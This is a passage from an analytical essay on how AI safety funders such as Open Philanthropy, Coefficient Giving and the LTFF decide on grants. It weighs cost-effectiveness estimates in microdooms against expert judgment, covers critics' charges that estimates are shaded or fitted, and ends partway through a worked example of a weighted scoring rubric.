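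### Hits-based giving and slow feedback

Karnofsky argued for hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. The organisation was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and he suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which is widely credited with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist who paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. In his view, most such successes lacked strong evidence beforehand. He therefore argued that a funder seeking successes on this scale shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts.

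He also argued that it should not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that staff would avoid good grants if the case for them depended on "diffuse, hard-to-summarize information" that would be too difficult to write up for the public. Investigators therefore wrote for the people who approved grants, and other staff later turned their notes into public pages.

Karnofsky still wanted to maximise expected value, but he thought funders often couldn't quantify it, so he considered the best and worst plausible cases as an approximation. For the imagined team that tests for hidden AI capabilities, the best case might be that a company catches a dangerous system before releasing it. The worst might be that the company releases a dangerous system because it passed a flawed test. These cases help a funder judge how much is at stake and how careful to be. But two teams with the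 same best case will look equally promising even if one is ten times as likely to achieve it.

Rare successes also make it hard to learn which kinds of grant work. Suppose that one kind produces a major success 1% of the time and another 3% of the time, so the second is three times as valuable. After 40 grants of each kind, there is a 67% chance that the first has produced no major success, a 30% chance that the second has produced none, and a 20% chance that neither has. That is a good reason to distrust a spreadsheet that contains either percentage, but also to distrust a grantmaker's feeling that one kind is better, because she has seen the same 80 grants.

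An outsider, Wildeford (2016), proposed a study in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* to answer the title's question, and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Berger writes that he struggled for years to describe Coefficient's track record crisply, until staff compiled a short summary in 2025 of its biggest wins. Such a list can show that the approach has produced successes, but judging the approach also requires knowing how many similar bets failed. Karnofsky acknowledged that his historical examples might have the same problem.

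Some useful results arrive quickly. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became the MATS training programme. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to about 100 at a time, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Grantmakers can therefore observe some outcomes, such as whether people enter the field, whether a team publishes and whether a company adopts its tests, but they still have to guess how much any of this lowers the risk of catastrophe.

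The current version of the hits-based policy relies more on outcomes of this kind. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving says it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It also suspects that both its models and its intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. This concession matters because replacing calculation with intuition could leave the optimism unchanged.

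### Guessed inputs and unstable rankings

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once told the head of an advocacy group that it might help if funders compared projects by microdooms averted per dollar. By 2025 he had changed his mind. He wrote to the same person that correct cost-effectiveness evaluations were very difficult, so grantmakers mostly had to make "best guess qualitative judgements", and he thought this was the standard view among them. The part of his message that the advocate published doesn't describe any estimates that had gone wrong, so it is better evidence of what grantmakers believe than of whether they are right. A sceptic might also object that this view spares grantmakers the work of making estimates.

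The advocate, whose group the fund had turned down, wasn't persuaded. He argued that if grantmakers can't estimate a project's effect to within a factor of ten, they probably don't know enough to choose between individual projects.

Research on cost-effectiveness models gives the manager some support. Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model that compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and found that much of a project's expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, even for fairly simple short-term projects. For example, a project that has a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units of benefit, and otherwise produces one unit, has an expected value of about 11 units. Changing the estimated chance to 0.1% lowers the expected value to about two units. It would take hundreds of similar projects to learn which estimate was better. Rethink Priorities concluded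 that its model was inadequate for definitive comparisons.

Whether such errors reverse a ranking depends on how far apart the two grants seemed to be. Suppose that each estimate multiplies four guesses, and that each guess has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the funder knows nothing else about the two grants, the chance that the better-looking grant really is better is roughly as follows:

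| How much better one grant looks | Chance that it really is better | Same chance if two of the four guesses are common to both grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 59% | 62% |
| 5 times | 70% | 77% |
| 20 times | 83% | 91% |
| 100 times | 93% | 98% |

An estimate this rough is quite informative when one grant looks 100 times better than another, but nearly useless when the two look about equally good, which is the usual problem near a funder's bar. Guesses that apply equally to both grants, such as how likely AI companies are to adopt any new test, cancel out, which makes the comparison more reliable. If most grants in the pool were really about equally good, a large apparent gap would more often come from an error.

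Unstable inputs are a good reason to ignore small differences between estimates, but not to ignore estimates altogether. Someone who prefers judgment could reply that grantmakers notice a hundredfold difference without a spreadsheet. That may be true within one kind of work, but people are bad at sensing the difference between a large number and one 100 times larger.

### Sequence and cluster thinking

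In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky had already explained why he might see no flaw in a calculation and still give it little weight. Sequence thinking means breaking a decision into questions, making a best guess at each answer and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and weighing their conclusions against each other. In cluster thinking, a very uncertain perspective can have only a limited effect on the decision, however large the benefit it implies.

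His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each, then reduces each estimate to allow for uncertainty. She halves the vaccine charity's figure twice, which leaves 25% of it. She cuts the space charity's figure by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccine charity and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. That leaves 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05, or one part in 8,000, of the original figure. The space charity still ranks higher if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which it easily might have been because the future could contain a vast number of people.

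The cluster thinker can do the same calculations, but she counts the space charity's higher figure as one point in its favour and doesn't trust it much. She puts more trust in expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities, which all favour vaccines, so she chooses vaccines. She gives no more weight to an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another than to an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

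The main argument for cluster thinking is that one bad guess can badly distort an estimate built from a long chain of guesses. Karnofsky mentions the economist Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death, which rests on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If each has a probability of 65%, the chance that they all hold is about 1.3%. If the true probability of one of them is one in 100,000, the chance falls to about two in ten million. People more often overlook a necessary condition than add an unnecessary one, so such chains tend to make unusual plans look too good.

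He also doubted that calculation removes the need for intuition. GiveWell warns that when one has to guess at the most important inputs, "it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion one wishes". The investigator who writes down 100 microdooms is using intuition about a quantity nobody has experience of. Karnofsky thought her intuition about the whole grant might well be better.

But he thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces unconventional ideas and lets other people see and criticise each step. He thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness work had probably helped more by making staff examine their views than by ranking charities. He also admitted that he had at first resisted several arguments he later considered extremely important, including longtermists' views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks. In 2014, most experts and conventional funders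 would have advised against giving large sums to AI safety, and a strict cluster thinker might have given their opinion enough weight to keep Open Philanthropy out of the field. Many funders entered the field because of calculation, so it would be odd to use the essay to dismiss calculation there.

Karnofsky claimed only that cluster thinking is better for choosing between options already under consideration. Even for those choices, other people can't see how much weight a cluster thinker gave each perspective. A cluster thinker who wants to fund a friend's project can give extra weight to "I trust this person" as easily as a sequence thinker can raise an input to a model.

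### What reasoning transparency requires

Funders who rely on judgment can reduce this problem by disclosing what they relied on. Muehlhauser described this practice for Open Philanthropy in 2017 and called it "reasoning transparency". He advised writers to open with a summary that links to the fuller argument, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

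Muehlhauser's list of acceptable kinds of support includes weak ones, such as a vague impression from talking to experts, a general intuition about how the world works, and a forgotten source that the writer remembers trusting. In a report on insomnia, he guessed that a better way to measure sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop. He added that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten, which let readers discount the guess accordingly.

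He let writers express confidence in words such as "likely", without calculating anything, and recommended probabilities only where they were worth the effort. He described GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes, as an extreme example that most writers shouldn't try to match.

The investigator in the imagined case could meet this standard without a spreadsheet. She might write that she recommends the $2 million grant mainly because two researchers she trusts consider the team's leader exceptional, and that she thinks the tests will probably fail but would be very valuable if they worked. She could also say that she has no evidence about whether AI companies would adopt the tests, and that she would have declined the grant without the two endorsements. A reader would learn more from this than from an unexplained figure of 2.5 microdooms per million dollars,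 because she says what would have changed her decision.

Disclosure doesn't make the judgment accurate, and writers can disclose only the influences they know about. Muehlhauser gave the example of his own report on consciousness, where he told readers that he had held its four main assumptions before he began and that the research had made him more confident in them, possibly because of confirmation bias. Readers could allow for this, but neither they nor he could tell how much the bias had affected him.

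The practice also helps only if funders follow it. In the hits-based essay, Open Philanthropy promised to share the main pros and cons of a decision, the premises behind it, the process, and what readers could do to reach a confident opinion of their own. The two sentences it published on AI Impacts a few months later fall far short of that. A funder that relies on judgment and publishes almost nothing may be honest, but outsiders can't distinguish it from one that relies on friendship or fashion.

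### What grantmakers know, and how well they use it

Karnofsky described his ideal grant as one where a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of a field is excited about a person whose approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to her superiors, but when they ask how it could fail, she has already thought about their questions. They know less than she does, so they should mostly let her decide.

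She may know things that no spreadsheet includes. For example, she may have watched the team's leader handle criticism, or heard from a former colleague that the last project succeeded because of someone who has since left. But she could use much of this in a calculation. Her opinion of the leader is already part of the basis for the 20% chance that the tests work. Coefficient says one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. If so, a funder could include a rating for past performance in a formula. Her private knowledge is a good reason to ask her for the inputs, but it doesn't follow that she should combine them in her head.

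In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between predictions that professionals made by judgment and predictions from formulas. The comparisons strongly favoured the formulas. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields, later published by Grove and colleagues in 2000. The professionals did better in no more than 5% of the studies. In the rest, the formula did better or the two did about equally well. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contributions, finds that his early conclusion has held up.

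In one of the early studies, a formula predicted patients' responses to shock therapy much better than psychiatric staff did. The formula's inputs were rather vague impressions of a kind that psychiatrists routinely formed, so a formula can be useful even when its inputs are subjective. This is a problem for cluster thinkers, who may be good at seeing a grant from several perspectives but have to weigh those perspectives in their heads, the step at which the professionals did worse. Karnofsky argued that successful forecasting systems, like cluster thinkers, combine several models, but many of those systems do so by formula.

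Experts sometimes have excellent intuition. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make decisions, tried to settle their differences in a 2009 article. They agreed that you can trust an expert's intuition if the environment is regular enough to be predictable from its signs and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

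Grantmakers meet the conditions for some parts of their work. Within a year or two, they learn whether a team hired well, published anything or broke up, and someone who has followed 100 teams may have learned to recognise the signs. Even here, the evidence is modest, since the investigators' forecasts that Prieto checked did only slightly better than always answering 50%. Grantmakers get no feedback on how a grant affects catastrophic risk. Karnofsky's test of whether staff have thought about the objections is sensible, but it favours people who argue well, and they may not be good at choosing grants.

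The network that provides a grantmaker with private information can also mislead her. Karnofsky wrote that staff were often friends with potential advisers and grantees, and that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. He accepted this difficulty because he thought excluding friends would mean losing some of the best ideas. He wanted staff to disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for opposing views and consult colleagues without such ties. Those are reasonable precautions, but five trusted people may recommend a project because they all heard about it from the same friend, in which case their recommendations amount to a single opinion.

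Defenders of judgment have a good reply to the research on formulas. Building a formula of the kind Meehl studied usually requires past cases with known outcomes, such as which patients recovered, to learn how much weight each sign deserves. No grant is known to have prevented an AI catastrophe, so nobody can fit a formula to that outcome. Someone could choose the weights or make them all equal, but nobody could check whether the result was better than an expert's choice.

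The reply doesn't apply to short-term outcomes. Coefficient has hundreds of scored forecasts about its grantees, and a funder could test whether a simple formula predicts missed milestones better than its investigators. If it did, investigators could use the formula to predict whether a team will deliver, and use their own judgment to decide how much delivery would matter.

Nobody can check whether experienced grantmakers reduce catastrophic risk more than a calculation would, so the lack of observed outcomes weakens the case for both methods equally. If neither has a record of success, a funder may reasonably rely on Karnofsky's 2023 argument that judgment saves staff time, though that argument weakens if AI tools make estimates much quicker.

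## The charge that estimates are fitted to conclusions already reached

Long before AI tools for making estimates existed, critics suspected that people choose a grant or a cause on other grounds and find the numbers afterwards. If these tools make an estimate quick to produce, they also let people quickly redo it until they get the answer they want.

The charge covers four kinds of behaviour. The crudest is back-solving, where an investigator works backwards from the result she needs to inputs that produce it. Shading is less deliberate. She thinks each input is her best guess, but when in doubt she picks the value that helps the project she likes. The third is selection. If people build models only for projects they expect to look good, or publish only the models that turn out well, readers get a flattering picture even when no input is distorted. Finally, people may insist on calculation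 while it supports their preferred cause and drop it when it doesn't.

Only back-solving and shading count as rationalizing, because they distort the inputs. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, since both produce the same spreadsheet. Linchuan Zhang and David Thorstad, two of the critics who have argued the case at length, don't accuse anyone of back-solving. Zhang writes mainly about shading and selection, and Thorstad about dropping the method and errors in published estimates.

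### How little distortion it takes

In the earlier example, the investigator credited the team that wants $2 million for AI tests with 5 microdooms. A colleague might divide the question differently. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and guesses that tests of this kind could address 1% of that risk. He gives the project a 10% chance of success. Because another funder might have paid for it anyway, he claims only half of the credit:

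0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.00005, or 50 microdooms

That comes to $40,000 per microdoom. He could have doubled or halved any of the four guesses without contradicting any data.

| Input | Halved | First guess | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of that risk the tests could address | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that the project succeeds | 5% | 10% | 20% |
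| Share of the credit due to this grant | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Microdooms averted | about 3 | 50 | 800 |
| Cost per microdoom | $640,000 | $40,000 | $2,500 |

The best and worst results differ by a factor of 256, but an honest person would rarely get either. If each guess were equally likely to be double or half the correct value, the errors would partly cancel, and 14 of the 16 possible combinations would give a result within a factor of four of the right answer. The errors of someone who wants the grant to pass don't cancel, because they all shift the result in the same direction.

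Each error can also be small. A grant that misses the bar by a factor of five will pass if someone raises each of the four inputs by half, for instance from 10% to 15%, because 1.5⁴ is slightly more than five. A reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time would find little to object to.

The choice of formula gives him even more latitude. With every input halved, the colleague's version still gives about 1.6 microdooms per million dollars, above the imagined fund's bar of 1. In the investigator's version, replacing a single guess put the grant below the bar. Someone who wanted to help the team could choose the colleague's formula without changing any inputs.

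A funder can remove some of this freedom by setting a single estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, since that chance is the same for every AI safety grant. This would cut the range from 256-fold to 64-fold.

Estimates also vary a great deal when nobody has anything to justify. In one experiment, six researchers estimated the relative value of nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. Most used two methods, and with each they gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. Often, one researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. Open Philanthropy had made the grants years earlier, so the researchers had no decision to defend. A large difference between two versions of an estimate is therefore weak evidence that someone fitted it to a conclusion they had already reached.

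The experiment's organiser also made a rough estimate for one of the grantees, the Centre for the Governance of AI. It combined a 12% chance that AI as capable as people would arrive before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would then build it, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it would go well. The organiser thought a better figure for that rise, the key input, might be anywhere from under 0.5% to over 5%. The published result was 810 microdooms, but the stated inputs give 1,620. The error lowered the grantee's result, so a critic who looked only for flattering errors would have missed it.

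### Zhang's examples

Zhang, who worked at Rethink Priorities, made his case in 2021, and his clearest example of shading comes from outside philanthropy. In the 1990s, a consultant wrote a cost-effectiveness analysis of a new medical device for the start-up that was developing it. The company paid well but applied no pressure. About a decade after the relationship ended, the consultant reread the article and found that almost every decision had slightly favoured the device, so the central estimate was in fact a best case. Peer reviewers hadn't noticed because each choice was reasonable, and the consultant had sincerely believed the analysis was objective. Twenty such choices, each raising the result by only 5%, would together multiply it by 2.65.

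Zhang illustrates selection with cryptocurrency start-ups. A friend in the business told him that nearly all these companies' business plans make sense only if bitcoin rises at least fivefold. People who doubt that don't found such companies, so the founders are optimists even if people in general are unbiased about bitcoin. Similarly, most people who estimate the value of AI safety work thought it valuable enough to make it their job.

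Zhang then gives examples from effective altruism:

| Organisation | What it assessed | What Zhang points to |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | How far its advice had changed people's careers | Ajeya Cotra questioned people behind some of its biggest claimed successes, and some gave it much less credit than it had claimed. |
| Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income | The value of members' future donations | It discounted them by 3.5% a year, when the rates implied by other groups were 10–20%. It also assumed that only 5% of members would lapse each year. |
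| Animal Charity Evaluators | The cost-effectiveness of animal charities | A 2018 critique found errors that were mostly too favourable. |
| Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat | Whether companies could mass-produce meat from cell cultures | It funded a sympathetic consultancy, whose results were much more positive than an earlier analysis by a sceptic. |
| Giving Green | Which climate charities to recommend | A critic disagreed with every original recommendation he investigated, after many effective altruists had accepted them quickly. |

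Some of these choices have large effects. A $1,000 donation ten years from now counts as about $710 at a discount rate of 3.5%, but only about $250 at 15%.

All five examples go in the direction Zhang's theory predicts. But none involves an estimate for an AI safety grant, and he hadn't checked all the underlying analyses himself. A year later he reported, and accepted, the criticism that a small group makes most of the important funding decisions in effective altruism and that few if any of his examples came from it. He added that it is hard to criticise reasoning that people keep private.

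He also observed that, as far as he knew, organisations' internal reviews rarely if ever conclude that their work isn't worth the money. He admitted that the pattern would be the same if the work really were unusually good. A reader offered CFAR as a counterexample, because it found that its early teaching of Bayesian reasoning (a way of updating beliefs in light of evidence) had little effect and abandoned large parts of that curriculum. But the reader thought this finding was mostly a subjective impression, so it isn't an example of an unfavourable cost-effectiveness estimate.

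### The ALLFED estimate, rebuilt

Zhang's one example from longtermism is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war that blocks out the sun. ALLFED used a published model to compare its work with AI safety. The model's inputs include the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, the chance of another catastrophe that kills 10% of the population, and how much difference ALLFED would make in each case.

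Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, went through the model cell by cell and put in his own figures where he disagreed. His disagreements included the probability of cost overruns and the impact of ALLFED's work if someone had to use it. The results below are the probability that money for ALLFED's kind of work does more good than money for AI safety:

| Version of the model | For the next dollar | At a scale of $100 million |
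|---|---|---|
| ALLFED's | about 95% | about 60% |
| Anders Sandberg's | about 100% | about 80% |
| Sempere's | about 50% | 15% |

Sempere endorsed his 50% but thought his 15% was too low. He wrote that the contrast made ALLFED's 95% look untrustworthy. Even so, he found the case for an organisation in this area relatively solid, since an even chance of beating AI safety is still very good. He was less sure that ALLFED could do the work competently and cheaply.

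Modest disagreements about inputs can produce even a fall as large as 95% to 50%. Suppose the comparison between ALLFED and AI safety has about a two-in-three chance of being right to within a factor of ten. Then 95% means ALLFED's central estimate of its own value was about 44 times its estimate for AI safety, and 50% means the two were equal. Lowering four inputs by a factor of 2.6 each would close that gap, and the reviewer and ALLFED could disagree by that much in good faith.

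The rebuild is also a single case, and Sempere knew ALLFED's answer before he began. A rebuild by someone who hadn't seen the 95% would be better evidence. Sempere warned readers not to rely on his evaluations for real decisions, and said that two earlier reviews of his contained significant mistakes. Sandberg's version was even more favourable than ALLFED's, so not every alternative version of the model has lowered the result. Zhang describes Sempere as an unconnected third party, but it is less clear that Sandberg was independent.

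Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities separately estimated that a hypothetical project to show that food production could expand quickly in a nuclear winter would cost about $260 million for each 0.01% reduction in existential risk, or $2.6 million per microdoom. That was about half of Rethink Priorities' rough maximum. But her 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion for the same reduction, a 1,200-fold range. The interval shows readers that the twofold margin is weak evidence that the project meets the bar.

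Five years after Sempere's review, someone at ALLFED responded to new AI-generated estimates of the organisation's value with several corrections, nearly all of which would have made ALLFED look more cost-effective. An organisation's staff are quick to notice omissions that make it look worse and have less reason to search for ones that make it look better, so their corrections could bias an estimate even if every one is right.

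### Thorstad on the method and the mathematics

In *The value of cost-effectiveness analysis*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks what happened to effective altruists' demand for estimates, and whether they discovered new arguments against cost-effectiveness analysis or came to find the old ones stronger. He thinks that if they can't say what those arguments are and when they became influential, critics may suspect that the explanation for the change is "sociological rather than philosophical".

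The forum user smountjoy recalled that some effective altruists used to dismiss political action because it had no detailed cost-effectiveness analysis. Some of the same people now promote longtermist projects that have only sketchy analyses or none. The user admitted to being one of them and attributed the change to reconsidering the arguments, but agreed that the situation "smells like motivated reasoning". Another user defended the double standard, arguing that misguided political work does harm, while most failed longtermist projects do little damage. Someone else replied that AI safety work can also backfire, for example by speeding up AI development.

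The charge of dropping the method doesn't fit Karnofsky very well. As smountjoy recalls, Karnofsky started with a narrow focus for practical reasons and broadened it as he learned more. He also set out his doubts about long chains of guesses in his 2014 essay, before Open Philanthropy made its large AI grants. The charge is more serious for people who rejected other people's causes for lacking an estimate and then exempted their own. Nobody seems to have counted how many did so.

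Thorstad has also looked for errors in longtermists' published estimates, and argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that many leading models overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. The journal *Ethics* published a version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

One of the mistakes is to confuse risk over the whole future with near-term risk. Suppose each of the next 1,000 centuries carries a 1% risk of extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving them all is then about 43 in a million. Removing this century's risk completely, a reduction of 10,000 microdooms, would raise that chance by less than half of one in a million. Someone who credits a grant with taking even one microdoom off the cumulative risk is therefore claiming that it raises that chance more than twice as much as removing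 this century's risk would.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that remain in later centuries. This risk made a very large difference in the earlier comparison with malaria nets.

Thorstad also criticises models that neglect how populations grow. *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, applies the point to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity settles other planets. If people move on only when a planet becomes crowded, and each settlement takes 1,000 years, the model supports work on existential risk only if the risk of extinction stays below about 0.145% per century. This limit is almost ten times lower than without the delay, and many longtermists believe the actual risk exceeds it.

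All three corrections lower the value of the future, so they affect how much money AI safety should get, not which team should get it. They don't show that anyone fitted the numbers to a conclusion, since people can make mistakes without wanting a particular answer. People also complain of errors in the other direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks the risk estimate in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is far too low.

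*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* rejects Thorstad's conclusion. It sets out the argument he attacks, that the future might hold 10⁵² people, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else. Dividing that figure by a trillion would still leave 10⁴⁰ people. But if no plausible correction could change the conclusion, the rest of the calculation has very little effect on the decision, which depends on whether the funder accepts the figure of 10⁵² and is willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

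### What defenders reply

Some defenders say it is unfair to accuse longtermists of fitting or abandoning such calculations, because longtermists never claimed to follow them. One reader of Zhang's critique made the narrower point that longtermists do use numbers and models, but don't believe in guessing the inputs, multiplying and obeying the result. Zhang had spoken briefly with three grantmakers about the role of cost-effectiveness analysis in their work, and their answers matched his impression that the role was small outside global health.

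If that is true, few AI safety grants rest on a fitted estimate, because few rest on any estimate. Zhang didn't find this reassuring. He wrote, "It's easy to lie with numbers, but it's even easier to lie without them". An investigator who decides by general impression gives others no specific figure, such as 10%, to dispute.

The same reader argued that longtermist questions are hard to model. The reader's example was a choice between jobs, which would require putting research, public communication, donations and future flexibility into the same units, then estimating how each job would affect them. The reader offered odds of 100 to 1 that Zhang couldn't build a model with well-supported inputs in 1,000 hours of work. Zhang replied that a method can work badly in a field and still be better than the alternatives. For example, experiments are less conclusive in medicine than in physics, but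 a trial is still a better guide than doctors' intuition to whether a drug works. The reader answered that nobody can run a trial of an arms race between countries. Neither offered a track record for the method they preferred.

A similar disagreement came up in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a 2023 discussion. One participant, CEvans, blamed the lack of concrete feedback, and thought that numbers might help grantmakers clarify their own intuitions but that the uncertainty was too great for a public ranking to be much use. Another, emre kaplan, gave what he called a somewhat cynical answer. He said effective altruists create evaluators to challenge the way other people give, and feel little need to challenge longtermist funding because they already dominate it. Both explanations could be true, and the lack of an evaluator doesn't favour either.

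Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that criticism falls hardest on the groups that are easiest to inspect. The reviewer who rebuilt ALLFED's model said he didn't think ALLFED was uniquely terrible, "but rather uniquely transparent". ALLFED became Zhang's example of inflated longtermist estimates because it had published an estimate that outsiders could examine and criticise. If donors respond by trusting ALLFED less than groups that publish nothing, they give every other organisation a reason to keep its spreadsheets private. Zhang agreed and added the reviewer's remark to his critique.

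Zhang also conceded that his evidence was selected. He had claimed only that his examples were what one would expect if motivated reasoning were common. He thought readers should conclude that some motivated reasoning exists in effective altruism and that it might be widespread. A proper follow-up, he thought, would examine all of the movement's impact assessments, or a representative sample.

### Telling honest uncertainty from fitting

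Zhang's main test is whether careful re-analysis nearly always makes an organisation's work look worse. If the original errors were honest, revisions should make the work look better about as often as worse, and five unfavourable revisions in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to Zhang's own examples, because he didn't choose them at random.

Even a random sample of funded projects could mislead, as Zhang recognised. If a funder estimates the value of 20 equally good projects, and each estimate has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, the project with the highest estimate will typically look about 3.6 times as good as it is. A later review will probably lower that figure, even though nobody favoured the project. To distinguish this effect from shading, a reviewer would have to redo the estimates for the rejected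 projects as well. Honest errors roughly cancel out across all 20 projects, so a general tilt towards optimism would still be visible in the average.

Estimates can also be too favourable because people forget to count some costs. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* gives the example of volunteers' time. If a charity spends $50,000 and uses 10,000 hours of unpaid work, valuing each hour at $10 would triple its cost. The list also warns about charities that hire talented people who would have done more good elsewhere, which is a real possibility in a field as small as AI safety.

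Reviewers have checked the direction of errors in only a few cases. Open Philanthropy's review of its tuberculosis drug trial raised the estimated return, and the internal forecasts that Prieto checked were fairly well calibrated. Nobody seems to have published such a check on cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety grants.

Evidence that investigators set their inputs after deciding to recommend a grant would be a more direct sign of fitting. Open Philanthropy came close to saying this in 2019, when it warned about its programme officers' calculations, but the warning concerned grants in American policy and scientific research, and it was a general impression rather than a count. For AI safety grants, any records that could show whether the inputs or the decision came first are in funders' private files.

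It would also support the charge if funders held back models with unfavourable results. The Open Philanthropy staff member who kept finding AI projects nearly as likely to do harm as good seems to have reached such results. Zhang thought it would help if the organisation published some of its internal analyses, though he understood that this might be too costly or reveal sensitive information. If staff chose which analyses to release, they could still leave out the unfavourable ones.

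Zhang wanted the community to pay relatively independent people to assess more than a dozen organisations, including Longview and the group of funds that includes the LTFF. He left out Open Philanthropy because, he wrote, so many organisations and researchers depended on its money that he didn't think an unbiased analysis was realistic.

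## The view that funders need formal scoring criteria

Many AI safety grants have no written estimate, so the independent assessors Zhang wanted would have little to examine. Some critics therefore think funders' main fault is too little formality. They argue that unless a funder writes down its criteria and their weights, nobody, including the people who made a decision, can tell what drove it.

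Jason Green-Lowe set out this argument in 2025. He led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and he was the advocate who disagreed with the LTFF manager about estimating microdooms. The centre closed that year after several funders declined to support it. Green-Lowe was therefore a disappointed applicant, and the funders' fuller reasons aren't public. (One retrospective on the centre blames its hiring mistakes as well as the funders.)

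### What the funders told the centre

Green-Lowe reported the replies he had received from five institutional funders:

| Funder | Reasons it gave | What Green-Lowe found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Good policy ideas, but doubts about political skill and a lobbying record too weak for an "especially high bar" | Scores, benchmarks, and any account of where the bar was |
| Longview | Good work, but more promising opportunities than its donors could fund | Any respect in which the centre fell short |
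| LTFF | A standard rejection, with no feedback because of the number of applications | Anything specific to the centre |
| SFF | Comments from recommenders, such as that other policy groups were better | Numbers, and which policy changes the other groups had achieved |
| Macroscopic Ventures | It had discussed the application with advisers and decided against it | Any reason |

Green-Lowe compared the first email with the six criteria that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had published for AI governance proposals. He could match the email to at most three criteria, and found nothing in it about strategic judgment, risks or scale. He also couldn't see how the organisation had compared an advocacy group with the researchers it funded instead. Longview attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends, and he asked whether it also makes them for proposals it rejects.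 If not, it must be rejecting proposals on some other basis.

A rejection email is a poor record of a decision because the funder may soften its criticism, leave out comparisons with rival applicants or protect a donor's privacy. Open Philanthropy could have had a detailed internal assessment. The emails show that applicants couldn't see how funders weighed their criteria, but they don't show that the funders had no method. The evidence about the LTFF is firmer, because one of its managers told Green-Lowe that the fund had no formal criteria.

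A week before publishing, Green-Lowe sent all five funders an advance copy so they could correct factual errors, and several people did. He wrote that none of the corrections affected his main point, that the funders judged grants by an informal and subjective method. A funder that didn't answer this claim may still have disagreed with it but not wanted to argue about an applicant in public.

He also checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the five funders' AI safety staff, and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. Profiles can omit things, but the finding is plausible for such a young field. He concluded that these grantmakers had mostly invented their methods or learned them from each other, and had too little feedback on results to correct bad methods. He suspected that staff who had been researchers favoured research over advocacy without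 noticing.

### A rubric with weights

Green-Lowe had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance, eight for providing as many flats as it had promised and two for raising clients' incomes. For results that couldn't be counted, the rubric described the goal in detail and gave points for each part. Independent judges scored the applications, the organisers averaged their scores, and everyone could see the final ranking.

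He wants AI safety funders to similarly publish weighted criteria, state what evidence earns each score, and use several judges. Staff could overrule the total score but would have to explain in writing why it was misleading.

Suppose that a fund can afford only one of two $2 million grants. One is for the imagined team's tests for hidden AI capabilities, and the other is for a campaign for a law that would require such tests. Three judges score each project from 0 to 5, with these averages:

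| Criterion | Evidence needed for a 5 | Test team | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Two similar projects finished on time, with results that others used | 5 | 2 |
| Path to lower risk | A company or legislature has committed itself to act on the work | 2 | 4 |
| Need for the money | Every other likely funder has declined | 3 | 5 |
| Low risk of harm | Outside critics have found no serious way for the project to backfire | 4 | 2 |

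If track record counts for 40% and the other criteria for 20% each, the totals are:

- test team: 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 3.8
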